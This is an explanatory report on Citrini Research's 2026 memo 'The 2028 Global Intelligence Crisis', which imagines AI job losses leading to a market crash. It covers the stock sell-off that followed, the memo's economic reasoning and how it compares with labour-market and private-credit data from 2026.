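# "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", Citrini Research's scenario of AI job loss and a market crash

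## The authors, the publication and the sell-off of February 2026

The investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a piece of financial fiction of roughly 7,000 words, on Sunday 22 February 2026. It takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. By then, in the story, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. AI has done everything its backers hoped for, but companies have used it to replace well-paid staff, who then cut their spending.

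AI agents, the systems that replace workers in the scenario, differ from chatbots in that they carry out tasks of many steps, such as booking a trip, with little supervision. White-collar work is office work done with information rather than materials, such as programming, accounting, law and management. Citrini says white-collar workers hold half of US jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, the purchases that households can postpone or do without. Much of their work runs on software as a service (SaaS), which companies rent by subscription, usually at a price per user, so a customer with fewer employees needs fewer subscriptions. Aggregate demand is all spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. Households account for most of it in the United States, so the loss of many well-paid jobs could hurt companies that never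 employed the people who lost them.

### The two authors

James van Geelen founded Citrini Research in 2023. Bloomberg reporters Vlastelica and Ford write in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that he had planned to go into medicine and worked as a paramedic while he studied. Fahrutdinov recounts in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* that his reputation as an investor began in late 2022, when he announced a bet against Silicon Valley Bank a few months before it collapsed. By February 2026 Citrini had more than 119,000 subscribers on Substack, a newsletter platform. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, called van Geelen the platform's top finance writer and reported his claim that his portfolio had gained more than 200% since May 2023. Van Geelen was not sceptical about AI, and the first piece Citrini published recommended the companies that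 build AI's infrastructure.

Alap Shah, chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, raised the question behind the memo. He is a former analyst at the hedge fund Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. In *Why My Article Just Tanked the Market* (2026), an interview with the technology talk show TBPN, he said that coding agents had, over the previous six months, transformed what his teams could do. He assumed that large corporations were a year or two behind. He had also noticed that jobs in the information sector, which covers parts of the technology industry, were already down 8% from their 2022 peak.

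Press reports credit both men, and the memo's acknowledgements do call Shah "our co-author". The same note divides the labour more narrowly: Shah contributed the idea, Citrini wrote this text, and Shah wrote two companion essays. (He told TBPN the day after publication that he had yet to finish the one about solutions.)

### From 22 to 27 February

Software shares had been falling for weeks before the memo was published. Investors feared that coding agents would let customers build their own programs, or let small rivals copy expensive ones cheaply. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 lost 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold shares in companies they thought AI would hurt. The selling had also reached insurance brokers, wealth managers and logistics firms. An earlier essay, Matt Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening*, had gone viral with a warning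 about white-collar jobs. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026), published four days before the memo, criticized Shumer's essay for containing no quantifiable data in its 4,783 words and said that AI was "trading on vibes and anecdotes".

Citrini published the memo for free on the Sunday and announced it in a post on X. The post had 19 million views within a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*, and by the end of the week van Geelen put the figure at 30 million. Views count appearances on a screen, so they don't show how many people read all 7,000 words.

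On Monday 23 February Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against subprime mortgages before 2008, shared the memo on X with the comment "And you think I'm bearish", as Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Cites This Interesting Thought Experiment From Citrini Research On AI* reported. The S&P 500 fell 71.76 points that day, or 1%, to 6,837.75, and the Nasdaq composite fell 1.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). A fund that tracks software companies lost 4.8%, according to a Bloomberg market report carried by The Edge Singapore. DoorDash, the food delivery company Citrini had made its "poster child" for disruption, closed 6.6% lower, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. IBM lost 13%, its worst day since October 2000.

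The next day, however, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix each rose more than 2.5%, to record highs, according to the Taipei Times (2026), which carried a Bloomberg interview with Shah. These gains were consistent with Citrini's scenario, in which the makers of AI chips keep prospering while the rest of the economy sinks, and Taiwan and Korea outperform, so an investor who believed it could have sold DoorDash and bought SK Hynix.

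By Wednesday the press was covering the episode itself. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". On Thursday, Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) reported a rebuttal from the trading firm. On Friday, van Geelen gave his account on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots.

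### How much of the fall was the memo's doing

Investors also had tariff news to weigh on Monday. CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday 20 February, and that he responded with a new 10% tariff on imports, which he raised to 15% on Saturday. The European Union and India suspended trade talks with Washington in response. WTOP's closing report listed the tariffs first and the fear of AI second.

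Reporters at the time tied IBM's 13% fall to an announcement on Monday by Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude. Anthropic said its coding agent could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. The memo never mentions IBM, and it is a mistake to count the fall among the memo's effects.

The evidence is better for the companies that Citrini did name. The table adds figures from Vlastelica and Ford and, for two companies, from the data vendor Fintool (2026).

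| Share or index | Fall on 23 February | Named as a casualty in the memo | Other news bearing on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1% | yes, as an index | new tariffs | WTOP |
| IBM | 13% | no | Anthropic's COBOL announcement | Vlastelica and Ford |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | yes | | SiliconANGLE |
| American Express | over 6.5% | yes | | The Edge Singapore |
| Blackstone, KKR | at least 6% | yes | trouble at some private credit funds | Vlastelica and Ford |
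| Visa, Mastercard, Uber, Capital One, Apollo | at least 4% | yes | for Apollo, as above | Vlastelica and Ford |
| ServiceNow | 4.6% | yes | weeks of selling in software | Fintool |
| CrowdStrike | 10.1% | no | fear of AI rivals in cybersecurity | Fintool |

A tariff on imported goods poorly explains why American Express and DoorDash fell more than six times as far as the index that day. The timing of the fall is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, written shortly before one o'clock that afternoon, Sosnick (2026) noted that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and briefly risen before fears about AI hit software shares and then financial ones. He gave Citrini's report as the reputed "proximate cause". Investors can absorb a tariff rate in seconds but need longer to read a long report, so a fall that began after the opening fits the report slightly better,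 although both had been public since the weekend.

Two facts suggest that the memo was not responsible for all of Monday's fall. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that Citrini never mentions, fell further than DoorDash or American Express, which the memo does name, so fear of AI was also moving the prices of other companies. Van Geelen also said on Odd Lots that the piece was a response to that year's sell-offs in software, financial technology and private equity shares, and an attempt to find one story that connected them. He had picked companies from sectors that were already sliding, so some of Monday's fall would look like the memo's effect even if nobody had read it.

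At the close on Monday 23 February, the software fund was about 35% below its September 2025 peak. Without that day's 4.8% fall, it would still have been about 32% below. The memo very probably deepened the losses of the payment and delivery companies that day, and it may have added to the fall in software. Closing prices cannot show how much of the index's 71.76-point fall the memo caused, and they give no support to the idea that it started the slide.

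### Why it spread

The memo spread partly because Citrini already had a large following among investors, Burry passed it on to his own followers, and anyone could read it for free. According to Fahrutdinov, Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he would not have made the report free had he known shares would react. He also said that investors were already worried about what AI would do to existing companies, and that the essay brought this worry to a head by spelling out a worst case. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) similarly treated the episode as a sign of how fragile sentiment had become while measurable effects of AI remained scarce. In South Africa, Gouws (2026) described in *Technology is rain* how worried professionals shared the piece in WhatsApp groups, and gave some of the credit to the writing, which he found easy to read for its length.

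The memo's form plausibly helped it spread, though nobody has measured whether the headlines, the named companies or the timing did the most. Citrini wrote it like one of its regular reports, in the past tense, with ticker symbols and invented future headlines attributed to real news services. In one, attributed to Bloomberg in October 2026, ServiceNow cuts 15% of its workforce and its shares fall 18%. An investor who held ServiceNow would have found that hard to read as an abstract remark about technology. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, which presented a Martian invasion as live news and frightened listeners despite occasional notices that it was drama. The comparison suits the memo's news-like form. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, published on Noahpinion,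 the economist Noah Smith observed that a big essay on how AI changes everything goes viral every couple of weeks. If so, the memo didn't need to be unusual to find readers, though it differed from those other essays in that its readers owned shares in the companies it discussed.

### What the authors said afterwards

The preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", and the closing lines note that it is still February 2026. A scenario works out what would follow if certain things happened, and can be worth writing even if its author thinks it unlikely. In StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a transcript of the Odd Lots interview, van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of perhaps 10 to 15% and said that his base case was probably much closer to that of his critics. He expected the disruption to take five to 15 years, compared with less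 than three in the memo. He added that he would not have named individual companies if he had foreseen 30 million views.

Still, a 10 to 15% probability is high for a crash this large. In the scenario, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and falls 38% to about 4,960, roughly 28% below its close on 20 February. An investor who had given the scenario no weight and then adopted van Geelen's odds would have reason to value the index about 3 or 4% lower, if nothing else in his outlook changed. The disclaimer makes Monday's selling hard to justify on the memo's evidence alone, since Citrini had offered an argument and no new facts, but it does not make the selling irrational.

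Kalshi, an exchange for wagers on events, soon listed a contract on "the Citrini scenario", which traded at 11.6% when the podcast was recorded. The contract pays out if at least three of five conditions are met, including unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. As one of the hosts remarked, most of these conditions describe an ordinary financial crash and need not involve AI, so the price is a poor measure of belief in Citrini's mechanism.

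Shah sounded less detached. He called himself "just the messenger" on TBPN, but he also said that the process would really begin in 2026. The Taipei Times reports that he thought US consumer demand could weaken in this way within two years.

The two men's financial interests differed. Citrini had no short positions (bets on a falling price) in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, according to Fahrutdinov's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Its model portfolio held Nvidia, Alphabet and other companies that stood to gain from AI. Shah told Bloomberg Television that his firm held "a set of shorts" against businesses it expected AI to disrupt, alongside a large holding in semiconductors. His published remarks did not list the companies, so it is unknown whether he profited from Monday's falls in the ones the memo names. He still had a financial stake in his thesis, which readers who saw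 only Citrini's denial would have missed. Both he and van Geelen said the size of the reaction surprised them.

Shah used the attention to tell Bloomberg that governments should consider taxing the incremental or windfall gains from AI and using the money to cushion job losses. He reasoned that AI could make the economy far larger and that the winners should keep winning, but that the state had to pass some of the gain to people whose work AI displaced. Otherwise, he argued, those people would spend less, and the resulting crisis would cut off the funding that AI development depends on. He gave TBPN no tax rate or definition of a windfall. Unlike Shah's proposal, the tax considered by a fictional administration in the memo is on the computing power used to run AI models. In a later interview, Hidden Forces' *Why History Can't Prepare Us for What Comes Next*, Shah discussed new corporate taxes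 among other measures.

His appeal was based on a scenario in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. He said on TBPN that the economy could "skate through" a loss of 2% of such jobs a year, but that losing 4 or 5% a year would call for much faster action. The 5% cut is modest beside the memo's headline figures. If white-collar workers make up half of employment, as Citrini says, it would put about 2.5% of all workers out of a job. Even if none of them found another, unemployment would stay well below the memo's 10.2%. The rest of the rise has to come from what Citrini calls the displacement spiral, in which lost salaries reduce spending and weaker sales lead companies to replace more of their staff.

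## How the memo gets from AI layoffs to falling demand

The spiral begins with a first wave of AI layoffs in early 2026, and by the second quarter of 2027 the US economy is in recession. The fictional part of the memo, which has its own title, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, gets from one to the other on four assumptions:

1. AI agents keep getting better and cheaper.
2. Companies adopt them within months.
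3. AI also does most of the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.
4. The government takes too long to replace the income those workers lose.

The spiral depends most heavily on the assumption that AI will create too few new jobs to replace those it eliminates. Citrini concedes that for two centuries technology created more work than it destroyed. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose for another twenty years. But Citrini argues that those new jobs required people, whereas AI is improving at the tasks a laid-off programmer would retrain for. In the scenario, AI creates some work, such as safety research and infrastructure maintenance, but it makes dozens of roles obsolete for each one it adds, and the new roles pay a fraction of the old salaries.

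Citrini offers no evidence for that ratio. If it were closer to one new job for each job lost, at similar pay, many people would still be laid off, but most would be earning and spending again before the drop in demand could cause more layoffs. Brady (2026), in *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*, reported that some employers planned to hire more people because of AI. Cognizant, an IT services company, planned to take on about 25,000 junior workers that year, a fifth more than in 2025, because AI gives less experienced staff access to expertise.

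The government could break the loop by giving laid-off workers enough cash to keep spending. Citrini acknowledges that Washington accepted deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic, but says everyone understood they were temporary. In the scenario, the administration is still considering proposals in June 2028, with unemployment above 10%. Brady pointed out that every consumer in a democracy also has a vote, which is a reason to expect politicians to act sooner.

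### ServiceNow in the memo and in October 2026

In late 2025, coding agents improve so much that a competent developer can copy the core of a mid-sized software product in weeks. Companies have already set their 2026 software budgets, so the effect comes with the mid-year reviews. One supplier expects to raise its price by 5%, but the customer's procurement manager says he is talking to OpenAI about replacing the product, and he renews at a 30% discount. Meanwhile, the first layoffs raise profits and share prices, and companies spend the extra profits on more AI.

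Citrini uses ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, to show how the layoffs hurt a supplier. When large customers cut 15% of their staff, they also cancel 15% of their per-user licences. A customer with 10,000 users now pays for 8,500. If it also negotiated a 30% discount on the rest, the supplier would keep about 60% (0.85 × 0.70) of its former revenue from that customer. ServiceNow does better than this in the scenario, where growth in the annual value of its net new contracts slows from 23% to 14%. It responds by cutting 15% of its own staff and spending the savings on AI. Those employees used other companies' software, so those suppliers lose licences too.

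In the memo, the threatened companies adopt AI fastest, because their shares have fallen 40 to 60% and their boards want lower costs. Citrini contrasts them with Kodak and Blockbuster, which resisted a new technology and slowly lost to it. Adopting AI makes sense for each company, but together they shrink the market they all sell to. By early 2027 the damage has spread from software to intermediaries, which earn a margin between buyers and sellers, as shopping agents cancel unused subscriptions and look for the lowest fee.

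ServiceNow's actual third-quarter revenue, reported on 28 October 2026, was $4.11 billion, 20.5% more than a year earlier and slightly above expectations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). Citrini's headline uses a different measure, and some of the growth may have come from companies ServiceNow had bought. Even so, this growth is hard to reconcile with customers cancelling licences on the scale Citrini imagined.

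ServiceNow's shares fell further than the 18% drop in the memo, closing 26.5% lower on 29 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026). By 17 November they had lost 38% since the results, Phillips (2026) wrote in *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days*. Investors disliked a forecast of slower growth in revenue already under contract for the coming year. That revenue had grown 20.5%, and ServiceNow expected growth of 18.5% in the fourth quarter, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 in *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. Citrini was right that a slowdown in October would frighten ServiceNow's shareholders, but the slowdown was small.

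A 15% staff cut would have removed almost 4,400 of the 29,187 people ServiceNow employed at the end of 2025. It laid off hundreds in July while reorganising around AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Worked Late. Woke Up Fired'* (2026). But its chief executive, Bill McDermott, said in an interview reported on 3 December that no one had lost a job because of AI and that headcount was flat. He said the company would otherwise have hired 6,000 people this year. Kobie noted in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (2026) that he did not explain this number, and that ServiceNow had added fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025.

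### Why weak sales would not stop companies buying AI

Ordinarily, a loop like this would slow down by itself. Companies invest when they expect to sell more, so falling sales should also reduce their spending on AI. Citrini answers with the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its employees lose $30 million in wages, its AI suppliers gain $15 million, and its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million.

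In this example, each extra dollar spent on AI saves two dollars in wages, so a company in trouble has more reason to spend it. If the company's sales fell by a tenth, from $110 million to $99 million, it would lose $6 million with its old costs but make $9 million with its new ones. Chip makers can keep prospering in the memo because struggling companies keep buying AI.

The example works only if AI can do $30 million worth of work for an extra $15 million. Citrini also goes too far in saying that the loop has "no natural brake". A company can replace each salary only once, and if it loses customers, it eventually needs less of everything, including AI.

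The effect on household spending also depends on who gets the $30 million. Half goes to AI suppliers, who pay staff, chip makers and power companies. The company can keep the other half as profit, cut its prices or hire. Barro argues similarly in *Good Things Are Good* that cheap software is bad for the companies that sell it but leaves their customers with wider margins and more room to expand. Household spending falls only if the people who gain the money spend less of it than the employees would have. Economists call the share of an extra dollar that someone spends the marginal propensity to consume. If the employees would have spent 80 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 40, household spending falls by $12 million.

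### Ghost GDP and the product manager

Ghost GDP is Citrini's name for output that statisticians count in the national accounts but that does not reach households as income they spend. Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office employees in Manhattan. The output is still there, but the salaries that used to pay for lunches, rents and holidays in New York have gone. (Economists objected that whatever the accounts record as output must also be somebody's income.)

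Citrini measures the change by the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. It puts the share at 64% in 1974 and 56% in 2024, and in its scenario the share falls to 46% by 2028, a larger drop in four years than in the previous fifty. Out of every $100 of output, workers would receive $46 instead of $56, or 18% less. Their total pay would also depend on how much output grew. If output grew 6% a year before adjusting for inflation, in line with the rates Citrini describes for 2026, total pay would be about 4% higher after four years, but prices would almost certainly have risen by more.

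Outside the scenario, the labour share was also falling in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported in September. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, quotes a calculation that hourly wages have risen 3% after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits have risen 50%. Most of that period came before capable AI agents existed, so they cannot explain the whole gap.

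The memo also follows a senior product manager at the software company Salesforce who earns $180,000 a year in 2025. She loses her job in a third round of layoffs, searches for six months and then drives for Uber, earning $45,000. Her income has fallen by three quarters, but she no longer counts as unemployed. Citrini asks readers to multiply her case by a few hundred thousand. If 300,000 people each lost $135,000 a year, the total would be about $40 billion, or 0.2% of the more than $20 trillion that US consumers spend each year. That is too little to cause a recession, so Citrini also relies on former professionals competing for driving and service jobs, which pushes down the wages of people who already do them.

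### Can a 2% job loss cut spending by 3 to 4%?

Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 to 4%, but its other figures imply a smaller drop. In the memo, white-collar workers account for 75% of discretionary spending. If 2% of them, with average spending habits, stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by 1.5% (2% of 75%). Most would still spend something, because in the memo they live on savings for two or three quarters and then take lower-paid work.

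The estimate could still be right if the best-paid workers lost their jobs first. For a 3% fall, the people laid off must have spent twice as much as the average white-collar worker, and for a 4% fall, about 2.7 times as much. Citrini does place the losses among high earners, and says that the top 10% of earners do more than half of all consumer spending. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs, so a 2% cut in white-collar jobs is 1% of all jobs. If all those jobs belonged to people in the top 10%, one in ten of that group would be out of work, and those laid off would account for about 5% of spending. They would need to cut their discretionary purchases by 60 to 80% to reach Citrini's range. This version requires layoffs that spare almost everyone below the top 10%. It also treats the whole group as employees, although some own businesses or live on investments, and those people tend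 to gain in the memo.

Saving by people who keep their jobs closes the gap more easily. By February 2027 in the story, professionals fear they will be laid off next and have started to save more. The 98% of white-collar workers who still have jobs do 73.5% of discretionary spending. If they cut theirs by 2 to 3.4%, that would account for the missing 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. If the people laid off only halved their purchases, those still working would have to cut theirs by roughly 3 to 4.5%.

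In both cases, at least half of the fall comes from people who still draw a salary. The memo's timing also suggests that their caution matters a great deal. Output has already shrunk for two quarters by the second quarter of 2027, but new claims for unemployment benefits do not jump to 487,000 a week until the third quarter. Citrini attributes the delay to high earners' savings, which would postpone cuts in spending but do little to postpone benefit claims. If layoffs were still modest in early 2027, fear and lower wages must have caused much of the fall in output. Frightened people can start spending again once layoffs slow, which makes the spiral easier to stop than Citrini suggests.

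A single 2% loss of jobs would probably not cause a recession either. Citrini puts consumer spending at 70% of GDP, so a 4% fall in discretionary spending would take 2.8% off GDP if all consumer spending were discretionary. The actual drop would be smaller, because a good part of consumer spending goes on rent, food and medical care. The loop has to repeat several times to cause a recession.

### The labour market up to December 2026

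Citrini dated some of its invented headlines to the autumn of 2026, and real figures for most of that season are now available. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) and Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) give the figures for October job openings. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) give those for November unemployment and pay. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. The Chinese financial site 中财网 published the firm's totals for cuts attributed to AI in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

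| Marker | In the memo | Actual figure | Date of actual figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings | below 5.5 million in October 2026 | 7.7 million | October 2026 | ABC News |
| Unemployed people per opening | about 1.7 in October 2026 | about 0.9 | openings in October, unemployed in November 2026 | ABC News, Money Tracker Daily |
| White-collar openings | sharp falls in software, finance and consulting, November to December 2026 | up 162,000 in finance and insurance, up 108,000 in professional and business services | October 2026, change from September | Irwin |
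| Unemployment rate | no sharp rise in 2026, 10.2% in June 2028 | 4.0% | November 2026 | Rainey |
| Pay after inflation | falling for most of 2026 | hourly pay up 3%, prices up 3.7% | roughly the year to November 2026 | Rainey |
| Announced job cuts attributed to AI | first wave in early 2026, no figure given | 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts | January to November 2026 | 中财网 |

Citrini was furthest off on job openings, which were about 40% above its threshold and at their highest since May 2024. Openings rose by 270,000 in the two white-collar sectors combined and by 214,000 nationally, so they fell slightly elsewhere. In the memo, white-collar openings collapse while those in construction and health care hold up. But the October numbers are preliminary and cover only one month, and the professional and business services sector also includes cleaners and security guards. Openings also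 don't measure hiring, and employers hired 104,000 fewer people in October than in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026).

The low unemployment rate is weaker evidence against the scenario, because Citrini did not expect the rate to jump in 2026. The rate also fell in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that average growth of 47,000 jobs a month over the previous three months was enough to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration was close to zero. Other economists found the November jobs report hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as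 economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

Falling real pay matches the memo, as does strong output combined with modest hiring. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, helped by investment in AI, while employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026. But higher energy prices, which ABC News linked to the conflict with Iran, would reduce real pay even without AI. Hiring was also much stronger than in 2025, when employers added 9,700 jobs a month.

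Announced layoffs attributed to AI from January to November were up 160% on a year earlier, but they are still small next to the numbers in the memo. With 6.9 million people unemployed at a rate of 4%, about 165 million Americans have jobs, and on Citrini's figures half of those are white-collar. Losing 2% of white-collar jobs would mean about 1.65 million job losses, more than eleven times the number of cuts that employers have blamed on AI this year. Employers' explanations are also unreliable, since a company with poor sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating.

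Announced job cuts for all reasons fell 41%, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, 16% more than in the same months of 2025. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, over 16 times as many as in October, and those employers now included insurers and makers of consumer goods. Citrini describes this kind of spread beyond software, but one month is too short to establish a trend.

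Layoff counts also exclude people whom companies like ServiceNow say they no longer need to hire. A graduate who can't find a first job spends less than she otherwise would, so fewer entry-level openings could weaken demand even without layoffs. But she has no large salary to lose and probably no mortgage. The later part of the memo, in which software companies and homeowners struggle to repay their debts, depends on established professionals losing incomes they have already borrowed against.

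## How the memo turns lost income into a market crash

The memo's 38% fall in share prices requires companies and households to stop paying their debts, in addition to layoffs. In Citrini's scenario, between early 2027 and June 2028, AI shopping agents take away the profits of middlemen, software companies default on their loans, and well-paid homeowners start to miss mortgage payments.

### Shopping agents, DoorDash and the card fee

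Citrini thinks intermediaries earn much of their margin because people renew insurance policies without comparing prices and order from the app they always use. In the story, an open-source shopping agent from Alibaba's Qwen AI team changes this in early 2027, and within weeks every major AI assistant can shop. Insurers had earned 15 to 20% of their premiums from customers who renewed passively, but AI agents now look for a better policy every year. In big cities, the commission for estate agents who represent home buyers falls from 2.5-3% of the price to under 1%.

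In the memo, DoorDash loses on both sides of its business. Coding agents let developers build a rival delivery app in weeks, and dozens do, offering drivers 90 to 95% of the delivery fee. Shopping agents then compare all of these apps for every meal, so DoorDash no longer benefits from being the app on the customer's home screen. But a new app also needs restaurants, enough drivers nearby and somebody to refund the customer when dinner does not arrive. Xu discussed the memo in *Agentic Checkout, Human Judgment, and the Marketplace Problem* and judged that "we are still early" with shopping agents. OpenAI had introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and had since extended it to some merchants.

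Card networks lose business next. When a customer spends $100 by card, the shop pays $2 to $3 in fees, most of which goes to the bank that issued the card. In the memo, AI agents avoid this fee by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar, which costs less than a cent. Mastercard reports in April 2027 that growth in purchases has slowed from 5.9% to 3.4%, and its shares fall 9% the next day. American Express suffers most because its customers are also the professionals losing their jobs.

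This part of the argument is weak because the shop pays the card fee, while the agent works for the shopper. She gains from avoiding her card only if the shop offers a discount worth more than her card's rewards. If the fee is 3% and her rewards are 2%, the two of them have about $1 to share on a $100 purchase. She would also give up her card's credit and fraud protection.

As with cheap software, customers save what the sellers lose, so this step does not by itself reduce aggregate demand. It contributes to the crash by adding banks, insurers and brokers to the companies that are losing revenue and cutting staff.

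### Software loans and the Zendesk default

Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds rather than by banks or the bond market. Citrini says it grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion by 2026. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), which models a similar crisis, also puts the global market at over $2.5 trillion, citing the Bank for International Settlements. *A Private Credit Veteran Warns* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the market at $1.8 trillion. Estimates vary with the funds and countries they include.

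Much of the money funded leveraged buyouts, in which a private equity firm buys a company partly with debt that the acquired company must repay. Software companies looked like ideal borrowers because their customers renewed subscriptions year after year. Some lenders based the size of a loan on a company's annual recurring revenue instead of its profit.

Zendesk, which sells customer service software, is the memo's main example. The private equity firms Hellman & Friedman and Permira did buy it in 2022, for $10.2 billion. According to Citrini, $5 billion of that came from private lenders led by Blackstone, in what was then the largest loan of its kind. In the memo's invented future, the rating agency Moody's downgrades $18 billion of debt owed by 14 software companies in April 2027. By September, AI agents resolve so many customer complaints that Zendesk's revenue shrinks. The company breaks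 the loan's conditions (its covenants), and the loan's value drops to 58 cents on the dollar.

At that price the lenders have lost $2.1 billion. The buyers' own $5.2 billion would absorb losses first, so if the price reflects what the lenders can recover, Zendesk is worth about $2.9 billion, 72% less than in 2022. For its value to fall that far, Zendesk would have to lose most of its business, not just grow slowly for a few years.

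Private loans rarely trade, so fund managers estimate their value. In the memo, managers lower their estimates slowly, from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 and then 85, while the share prices of similar listed companies imply a value of 50. Investors therefore learn of several years of losses at about the same time.

### Why locked-up money might still lead to forced sales

Citrini concedes that private credit should survive defaults like these. Investors in a typical private credit fund have committed their money for seven to ten years, so if a loan goes bad, the manager can wait and recover what it can instead of being forced to sell at 58 cents on the dollar. A bank can fail within days because its loans run for years but its depositors can withdraw at any moment.

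But some of this patient money belongs to people saving for retirement. Over the past decade, large asset managers bought life insurers, which sell annuities: a customer pays a lump sum and the insurer promises an income later. The managers invest that money in loans they arrange themselves and earn money from both businesses. In the real world, Apollo owns Athene, KKR owns Global Atlantic, and Brookfield bought American Equity for $4 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *Life insurers' love of private assets risks sudden shocks*.

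Regulators require an insurer to hold its own capital against its investments, and more against risky ones. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of private loans and must hold $50 million against them. If its regulator doubles the requirement, the insurer has to find another $50 million or sell half the loans. In the memo, New York and Iowa tighten their rules in November 2027, when investors are already reluctant to buy such loans or to put new capital into insurers. Moody's warns that it may downgrade Athene, Apollo's shares fall 22% in two days, and the stock market crashes that month.

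Offshore reinsurance makes the panic worse. An American insurer can pay a reinsurer in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, often one with the same parent company, to take over its promises to customers. The rules there let the reinsurer hold less capital against the same loans, and it may also bring in outside investors. In the memo, when the loans default, nobody can tell which of these companies bears the loss.

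These arrangements also exist on a large scale. Life insurers have $836 billion of reserves in Bermuda, according to a Moody's figure that GlobalCapital reported. The newsletter *Eat The Pension* quotes a filing in which Athene states that its Bermuda subsidiaries hold "a significant majority" of its capital. Nathan Houdek, writing as chair of a committee at the U.S. National Association of Insurance Commissioners, called for immediate action on offshore reinsurance, as Retirement Income Journal reported in *Stark warning about offshore reinsurance from NAIC Committee Chair*. He estimated that about 70% of the life insurers using certain offshore jurisdictions held comparatively risky assets.

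The rating agency S&P tested 57 life insurers against five hypothetical private credit crises, the worst with roughly double the default impact of the 2008 financial crisis. Even then, only two insurers might face a downgrade and about half would see no meaningful effect on their capital, according to a summary by the Pinpoint Policy Institute. This is good evidence that defaults alone would not bring down the industry, but weaker evidence against the memo, where the sales begin because regulators raise their requirements.

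Customers could also force insurers to sell assets by cashing in their policies early. Raghunathan, a former chief risk officer of Apollo, warned of this in the Financial Times' *Former Apollo risk chief says some new life insurers could struggle*. He thought some insurers owned by asset managers had underestimated how quickly they might need cash. In the memo, regulators force the sales instead, by raising requirements. But regulators could phase in the increase over several years to avoid a fire sale, and Citrini does not explain why they wouldn't.

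### Private credit in 2026

Investors marked down software loans well before the memo's first downgrade in April 2027. Yields on these loans rose from about 9% early in 2026 to more than 13% in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026). A yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. A loan with three years left that pays 9% interest yields 13% at a price of about 91 cents on the dollar. That price is close to the first markdown in the memo but well above Zendesk's 58 cents.

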